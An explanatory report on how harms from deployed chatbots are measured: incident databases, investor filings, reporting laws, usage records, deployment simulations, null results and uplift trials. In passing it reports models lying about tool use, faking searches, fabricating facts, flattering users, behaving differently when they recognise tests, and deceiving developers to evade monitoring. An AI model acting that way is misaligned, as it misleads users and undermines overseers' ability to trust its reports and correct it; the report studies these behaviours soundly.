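Mengesha and colleagues first used the databases to estimate a minimum number of harms. They used a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many instances of the harm each described. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

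The number of known victims rose less sharply than the number of entries. The two entries from 2024 each concerned one suicide. Of the 12 from 2025, six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies. The other three were composite entries, which describe a broad pattern instead of a single event. One of them covered a warning from the American Psychological Association.

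The other two composite entries produced almost the entire increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The OpenAI entry arguably shouldn't count towards harm at all, because it counts people exposed to a possible bad reply rather than the bad replies themselves.

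The researchers' software is meant to give no result if either year has fewer than three matching entries, so the two entries from 2024 were too few to establish a trend. The OECD's monitor had more matching entries, with 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite entries, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore based their main estimate on other sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to their estimate of how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

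OpenAI had also published results on how often its models gave undesirable replies in difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers used these results to derive a rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
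| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Bad replies rose in total but fell per conversation, so the researchers classified the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence. They also ran a simulation in which each estimate of harm could be off by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. In the simulation, Mitigating had a weight of 58.6% and Escalating 9.8%, while the remaining 31.6% was unclassified. The researchers chose those margins of error by rough judgement, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

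The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, because OpenAI's results came from conversations chosen to be challenging and its models presumably do better in ordinary ones. The evidence of improvement therefore comes from testing the models on hard cases, not from observing the responses people received.

The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT did, and at the same time. If a third of the conversations in 2025 were on platforms that hadn't improved, the share with a bad reply would have been about 42% instead of 33%. That is still lower than 60%, so the conclusion that the share fell is fairly robust. But the average could hide a worsening problem among teenagers on companion apps, who feature in most of the prominent cases.

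Even a perfect count of bad replies would not show how many injuries occurred. The monitoring method doesn't address whether such replies cause people to harm themselves.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies' disclosures could make up for some of what the news misses. American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harms AI actually causes.

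Researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event by a company involved in it. In half of these cases (950), the company did not disclose the incident's type of risk either before or after. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

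Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms. These include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after.

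To check whether this gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. With random matching, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of social system harms, but they actually did so for 1%. This is probably because companies disclose risks that could cost them money. A crash leads to lawsuits and recalls, but when misinformation harms the public in general, individuals rarely have a legal claim.

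The 50% figure makes the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because a general sentence about the right type of risk counts as disclosure. But disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose risk never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Even if every company reported thoroughly, filings could not replace incident databases, because most incidents involve no registered company. OpenAI, which was outside the sample, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study takes its incidents from databases that rely on news reports, so it can't detect harms that both journalists and companies missed.

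Companies' internal monitoring seems to find few of the incidents that become public. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24. That figure probably understates how much companies find, because a problem that a company discovers and fixes quietly is unlikely to make the news.

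### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could provide a more complete record than news coverage, but existing laws cover only severe cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in three of these laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two American laws apply only to a few companies that develop the most advanced models.

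| Law | What companies must report | Must harm have occurred? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Yes for general-purpose models with systemic risk; due from August 2026 for high-risk systems, but possibly delayed |
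| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model; certain deception by a model | Not for deception | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Not for deception | No, starts in January 2027 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, as ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* notes. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, the AI Act allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the obligations on these systems, so this part of the law may have had little effect so far.

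California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The exception for deception covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, meets the definition only if it results in death or injury.

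These laws would treat a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot differently. It could be a serious incident in the EU, whose definition includes deaths that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly". In California a single such death would probably not qualify, because it would be neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. A false belief would not qualify under any of the three laws unless it led to one of the listed harms.

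None of these laws will soon give the public a better count. In the EU, reports go to authorities with no requirement to publish them, and neither American law requires public disclosure. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it specifies no method for analysing the results.

### Lessons from drug safety

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including discovering new risks and estimating risks for insurance. Reports are much better suited to the first use, because insurers need to know how often something goes wrong, which is hard to estimate from reports. Drug regulators have worked with this limitation for decades.

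Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators, who look for drugs and side effects that appear together unusually often. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports about a new painkiller (4%) mention liver damage, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. That fourfold difference is a signal worth investigating.

These reports don't show that 4% of patients suffer liver damage. The 1,000 reports could come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and many people with side effects never report them. Some of the patients would have developed liver damage anyway, and a news story about the drug can prompt a rush of reports. To estimate the risk, researchers need studies of patients' records, which show how many people took the drug and how many of them fell ill compared with similar people who didn't take it.

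The same comparison could work for AI. If self-harm made up 10% of reports about one companion app and 2% of those about other chatbots, regulators would have a reason to investigate the app even without knowing how many people use it. The app might be dangerous, or it might attract more people who were already at risk.

Mengesha and colleagues name drug-safety registries as an example of direct measurement, their strongest tier of evidence. That label fits a registry that follows every patient who takes a drug, but not a collection of voluntary reports. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to a patient registry would be developers' own usage records.

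## What can the records of deployed systems reveal?

An incident database contains only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. A developer's usage records also cover the conversations that nobody complained about, so unlike incident counts, they let the developer estimate *prevalence*, the share of conversations in which something occurs. But these records end when the conversation does, so they miss the many harms that happen later and somewhere else.

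### Estimating how often a rare event occurs

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a developer draws a random sample and has a language model classify each conversation, for instance by whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm. People then label some of the same conversations. The developer compares their labels with the model's to measure how often the model misses real cases and how often it flags false ones, then uses those error rates to correct the estimate of how common such cases are.

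The correction matters most for rare events. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A sample of 100,000 would then look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8 in 100, are harmful. The classifier is rarely wrong about a harmless conversation, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A developer who reported the flagged share (1.09%) as the prevalence would overstate it almost elevenfold. The corrected estimate is

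*prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false-alarm rate)*

which here is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001.

This works because the example fixes the false-alarm rate at exactly 1%. A real developer has to estimate that rate, and even hand-labelling 10,000 harmless conversations would only narrow it to between about 0.8% and 1.2%. At 0.8% the formula gives a prevalence of 0.32%, three times the true figure, and at 1.2% it gives a negative one.

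It is usually better to have people read the flagged conversations. If they read all 1,089 and confirm 90, the false-alarm rate no longer matters. Missed cases are harder to deal with, because reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged conversations to find one. A developer can instead test the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses in practice.

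Even a correct prevalence of harmful conversations doesn't give the number of people affected. If a million people each have 100 conversations a year and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, there are 100,000 harmful conversations. If these were spread at random, they would involve about 95,000 people. If each person affected had 50 of them, they would involve only 2,000 people, who would probably be much worse off.

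### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Records of one model's conversations can help a developer predict how often the next model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers had its real replies graded in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

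OpenAI's ordinary evaluations use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared how well these evaluations and the simulation predicted changes in nine kinds of forbidden content across three model launches. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the evaluations in 7. Three of the evaluations' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe replies from any model and so couldn't detect a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the evaluations in 16.

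The simulation also looks more like real use to the model than ordinary evaluations do, which matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of ordinary evaluation as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. The table gives some of these forecasts per 100,000 replies.

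| Misbehaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a faithful copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

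Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is useful because developers most need warning of changes, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

A good forecast also doesn't prove that the graders are accurate. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect, but the predicted and measured rates will both be half the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they report the graders' output without correcting it for errors. The false-alarm rate must be tiny for at least the rarest categories. Graders flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, so the false-alarm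 rate can't be higher than that, although any share of the flagged replies could be mistakes.

The method can miss very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

OpenAI now uses the method alongside its other checks before release. It estimates how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but not how that behavior affects people. Replies in the "emotional reliance" category became two and a half times as common with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI could not determine from any forecast or grader whether its users had become more dependent, or whether those who had were worse off.

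### How often people have conversations that could harm them

Usage records are at their best as a measure of exposure. Before the 2026 midterms Anthropic, which develops Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives these shares for the United States:

| Subject or request | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
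| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |

The smallest shares are based on very few conversations. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% would be five, and another week could easily have produced two or nine. The largest share depends on what counts as politics, and Anthropic's broad category includes people who want help with government services.

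Exposure also changes quickly. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the earlier sample, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Using data from Anthropic's Economic Index, freesystems also found in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* that people got information from Claude rather than recommendations. But Anthropic reports that requests for help deciding how to vote were much more common for ballot measures and judges. Voters presumably know less about these contests, so a slanted answer might have more influence there than the overall figures suggest.

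A 0.51% share of conversations could still involve many voters. If people have 20 conversations a week and those about the election are spread evenly, about one in ten people would have one each week. Fewer people would be involved if keen followers of politics have several each. The figure is an upper limit on exposure to misleading election advice because it includes conversations in which Claude's answers were accurate and balanced.

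Anthropic's researchers have also looked for conversations that may weaken people's judgement. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* describes a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. About 1 in 1,300 involved "reality distortion", which may leave the user with false beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 involved "action distortion", in which Claude may take over a decision, for example by writing a complete script for the user to follow.

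These rates correspond to roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample. A classifier false-alarm rate of just 0.05% would account for 750 of the 1,150. The Biggish also reports that such patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because Claude changed or because more people started bringing it their personal troubles.

A transcript shows what a user later did or regretted only if the user comes back and mentions it. A user who sent a message Claude wrote and lost a friend over it might mention that, but a user who has fully accepted a false belief has no regret to report. Counting regrets would therefore miss the people whose judgement suffered most.

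### What happens after the conversation

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to eliminate chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain, and they could never retrieve the conversation. At best, OpenAI could have seen the conversation but not the poisoning that followed.

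The computer scientist Filippo Menczer and his co-authors on that paper argue that such harm is largely invisible outside the companies. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, a harmful drug prompts a report to regulators, and a misleading advertisement stays where regulators can find it. A chatbot's advice usually leaves no such record. Its fluent answers also give people no sign that anything went wrong, so a patient who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the conversation. About a third of American adults had used AI for health information or advice by March 2026, so many people could be exposed.

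People can often reopen their old conversations, and Adam Raine's parents based much of their lawsuit on his, so DeVerna and colleagues go a little too far when they write that no record exists outside the platform. But there is still no routine way to connect a conversation with a medical outcome. Two of the paper's proposals would help: a right for people to obtain their own health conversations and show them to a doctor, and a system for reporting harm like the one for drugs' side effects.

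Even if every patient could retrieve every conversation, a company's records would leave out much of what matters:

- **Later beliefs.** A user who writes "that makes sense" may have forgotten the argument a month later, and someone who argues back may come round to it.
- **People who never used the system.** They may believe a false claim that a friend got from a chatbot, or scroll past AI-written health advice without knowing what produced it. They are also the obvious comparison group, so the records alone can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.
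- **Models that people run themselves.** Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a suitable computer can then use the model without the developer seeing the conversations. People who want to do harm have a particular reason to choose such a model, so company records probably undercount deliberate misuse.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied these gaps for AI systems in general by holding three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewing the literature. It published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues). According to RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, the report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

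The consultancy iason summarises the difficulties NIST found. Logs are fragmented across systems. When one company builds an app on another's model, for example, neither may have the whole record. Reliable ground-truth data are hard to collect, and without them nobody can measure a classifier's errors. Effects on society are especially hard to monitor because researchers lack meaningful measures of them and can't easily track them once a model has spread widely. Cost, staff shortages and weak incentives make these problems worse.

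### Access for outside researchers

Developers decide almost entirely who else can study conversations with their chatbots. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR, each design a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies outsiders had run on an AI company's own usage data. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't block findings just for being inconvenient.

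The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. That is useful evidence about exposure to harm, but it depends on Claude's judgement of what is consequential, and nobody could check those judgements against the conversations.

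Anthropic had the groups try out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original conversations. But people use Claude differently from the chatbots in WildChat, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude. Anthropic also already had relationships with the groups and trusted them. That was sensible for a pilot, but a company's critics would need access too.

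WildChat can partly replace private records. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with it, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. For a given category of misbehavior, they could pick which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders could use this method to compare companies, but only roughly.

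Researchers can also get records from users instead of companies. European privacy law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users who exercised this right and shared 138,000 conversations, dating back to December 2022. The researchers could also question these users directly, which Anthropic's partners could not do. A study that also regularly surveyed users' health, mood or beliefs could link their conversations to later changes.

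Donated conversations can be biased because donors choose whether to take part and sometimes what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which uses 553 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, acknowledges this bias. People may hold back the conversations that would reveal harm. Donated samples are also too small to study rare outcomes. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 users, a study of 300 people would have about a 3% chance of including one of them.

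The law gives outside researchers more access to data from social media than from chatbots. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request public and non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines (*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2025). The rule covers private chatbot conversations only if the chatbot is part of one of these platforms or search engines. It should be more useful for studying how AI-generated falsehoods spread after someone posts them.

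Researchers have been able to submit requests through an official portal since September 2025, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), but they must also justify their use of personal data under privacy law. But *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that the tools platforms provide for vetted researchers omit important details, distort the picture, and strictly limit how much data researchers can collect. Ordinary users and companies that copy data from websites can see more. DeVerna and colleagues also conclude that platforms fall well short of what the law requires.

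### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and someone who confides suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT has not agreed to let a university read them. Removing names is not enough, because the details of a conversation can identify the person who wrote it. Giving more groups access also makes a leak more likely. DeVerna and colleagues, who want more access, accept that any rule must specify who may see which data, and with what protections.

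One way to protect users' privacy is to release only totals, as Anthropic did in its pilot. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the pilot's data. This approach protects users well, but researchers have to trust the classifier, and any rule that suppresses small categories to protect individuals would also hide the rarest harms. Companies could also ask users for separate permission to share their conversations with researchers. OpenAI's simulation already used only conversations from people who had allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. However, people with the most sensitive conversations would probably be the most likely to refuse.

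A third possibility is to let a few independent reviewers read conversations in a secure setting, without taking copies away. In the example of 100,000 conversations, they would need to read only the 1,089 that the classifier flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to put an upper bound on how many harmful conversations it had missed. Companies already process all these conversations with their own tools, and their staff sometimes read them, so privacy is a good reason to limit what outsiders see but a weak reason to let only the companies check their figures.

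## What follows when no harm has been observed?

If studies and company records turn up no cases of a particular harm, that is more reassuring when the researchers observed many people and were likely to notice a case. Finding no cases is less reassuring for a model that might help someone start an epidemic than for a flattering chatbot, which a company can fix quickly.

### How large a harm could go unseen

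Suppose researchers follow 3,000 users of a chatbot, and none of them develops a delusion because of it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually take the upper limit to be the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000*

When a study finds no cases among *n* people, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. This shortcut is called the *rule of three* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

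| People observed without a case | Highest compatible rate | Cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero in every row. But they assume that the people observed resemble other users, that every case appears before the study ends, and that the researchers notice it. If only half of the cases appear in time and researchers notice a fifth of those, then

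*upper limit = 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 1 in 100*

The 3,000 people are then worth only 300, and the harm could affect ten million people out of a billion.

The rule of three applies only if researchers can tell which cases are due to the AI. Loneliness and suicide also occur without chatbots, so researchers have to compare users with a control group, which usually takes far more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

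*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares affected in the two groups. Detecting a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 40,000 people in each group. With 1,000 in each group, researchers would miss it more than nine times out of ten.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. A trial would need about 4.3 million people in each arm to detect a rise in a vulnerable group's yearly suicide rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000.

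### Showing that an effect is small

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there is no difference, because a small enough study will almost never detect one even if it exists. To show that an effect is small, researchers have to state in advance how small, then test whether the effect is below that limit.

Suppose the limit is 1 percentage point. In an *equivalence test*, researchers try to reject both the hypothesis that the AI raises the outcome by at least 1 point and the hypothesis that it lowers the outcome by at least 1 point. They can reject both at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1. If only an increase would be harmful, they need only check that the upper end of the interval is below +1.

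| Invented trial | People per group | Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 points | −5.8 to 5.8 | No | No |
| B | 40,000 | 0 points | −0.6 to 0.6 | No | Yes |
| C | 400,000 | 0.3 points | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

Trial C is much more reassuring than trial A, which is compatible with a shift of more than 5 points, even though a headline could report that C found an effect and that A and B found nothing. Similarly, in the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, the interval for the hypothetical vote ended at 3.7 points, which makes a 5-point shift unlikely but not a 2-point one.

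American drug regulation offers a precedent. In 2008, after concerns that a diabetes drug caused heart attacks, the Food and Drug Administration told makers of new diabetes drugs to show, with a 95% confidence interval, that their drug did not increase serious heart problems by 80% or more. They had to show this before approval. If the interval did not also rule out an increase of 30%, the company generally had to run another trial after approval. Regulators could set similar limits for AI, but they would have to decide how much harm is tolerable, and they couldn't do that with statistics alone. The same increase in the rate of harm affects far more people when a system is widely used. An increase of 1 percentage point would harm 10 more people in a clinic with 1,000 patients, but 10 million more among a billion users.

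### When silence is weak evidence

Outside a planned study, "no harm observed" usually means that nobody has reported any. The lack of reports is informative only if somebody would probably have noticed the harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain harm exists. If journalists and researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding it by now, the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 2%. With only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 18%.

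This is why the absence of deepfake scandals in the 2026 midterms counts against one large deception but hardly against many small ones.

A study can also miss harm because it ends too soon. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, so a study that followed new workers for a year would have found almost none of these cancers. Nobody knows how long heavy reliance on a chatbot takes to affect a person's judgement or friendships, if it does, and most trials so far have lasted only weeks.

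Null results about AI also go out of date faster than those about drugs, because a drug's chemistry stays the same. A trial published in 2026 may have tested models from 2024, and people may since have learned to use chatbots differently. Newer models could be safer or more dangerous, so an old null result gradually stops being evidence about whether current models cause harm.

### When waiting for harm makes sense

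When harms are frequent and reversible, companies and regulators can learn from them as they occur. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and restricting it in advance would have required predicting a problem that the company's own tests had missed. Capability also poorly predicts which ordinary systems cause harm, so rules based on it alone could burden harmless products and fail to cover harmful ones.

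With that approach, people are harmed before the problem is found. It is easier to justify if the harm is mild, somebody is measuring it, and the company can reverse it. X could stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, but it couldn't recall the pictures that others had saved.

For rare catastrophes, waiting defeats the purpose of the rule. An attack that would kill ten million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year causes an average of 100,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without an attack to rule out a risk that high, and the technology would change within a year.

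Decisions about such risks therefore have to rest on other evidence, mainly on what a model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of this industry body gather it. Developers specify in advance which capabilities would create an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. They then use three kinds of assessment:

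- A relative assessment checks whether a new model is weaker than an earlier one that the developer has already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill whose absence, according to experts, prevents most people from causing severe harm.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a safe version of a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

Relative assessments take the least effort, but they carry over any mistake made in assessing the earlier model. If a developer judged that model safe largely because nothing bad had happened since its release, the judgment that the new model is safe depends on the same weak evidence. Bottleneck assessments depend on experts being right about what holds attackers back.

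Capability evidence is also asymmetric, because a model that could contribute to a catastrophe may never do so. Developers who act on capability alone will add some unnecessary safeguards, which is reasonable if failing to prevent a catastrophe would be far worse.

Near misses can add to the evidence, because a blocked attempt shows that people are trying to cause harm even though none results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a reply to critics by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because it had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons.

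### Uplift studies

Uplift studies are a middle ground between testing a model on its own and waiting for harm to occur. They compare people who have a model with people who have only existing tools, so, unlike benchmarks, they account for users' mistakes and for what people could do without the model. They can't show whether anyone would attempt the harmful act.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The main result is a ratio:

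*uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it*

If 2% of people complete a task with web search and 10% do so with the model, the uplift is 5. The model-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or only pass on the model's answers. For ethical reasons, the tasks must be safe substitutes for harmful ones. Before relying on a substitute to predict performance on dangerous tasks, the paper proposes checking whether it predicts performance on similar safe tasks.

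If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. The paper treats this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, and calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible without the model, but a small study can easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 people will succeed.

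In safety research, missing a real danger can be a worse error than raising a false alarm, which is what researchers usually worry about most. The paper therefore recommends recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, for example a ratio of 5, and running equivalence tests when researchers find no uplift.

These studies take months, while developers release new models every few weeks. The paper suggests using the results of past studies to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is alarming. This would save time, but it assumes that benchmark scores and uplift are closely related, and the largest trial so far gives reason to doubt it.

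### A trial with novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by an organiser of the trial described next. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet.

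Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant was in. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
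| Succeeded at the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In a combined analysis of the tasks, devised after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

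Whether this is reassuring depends on the smallest uplift that matters. The trial is good evidence that these models did not give these people a fivefold uplift, but it leaves open whether they gave them a twofold one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

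Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group considered the models less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues found something similar with medical advice. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which makes the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But they tested beginners rather than trained biologists, and used models from mid-2025.

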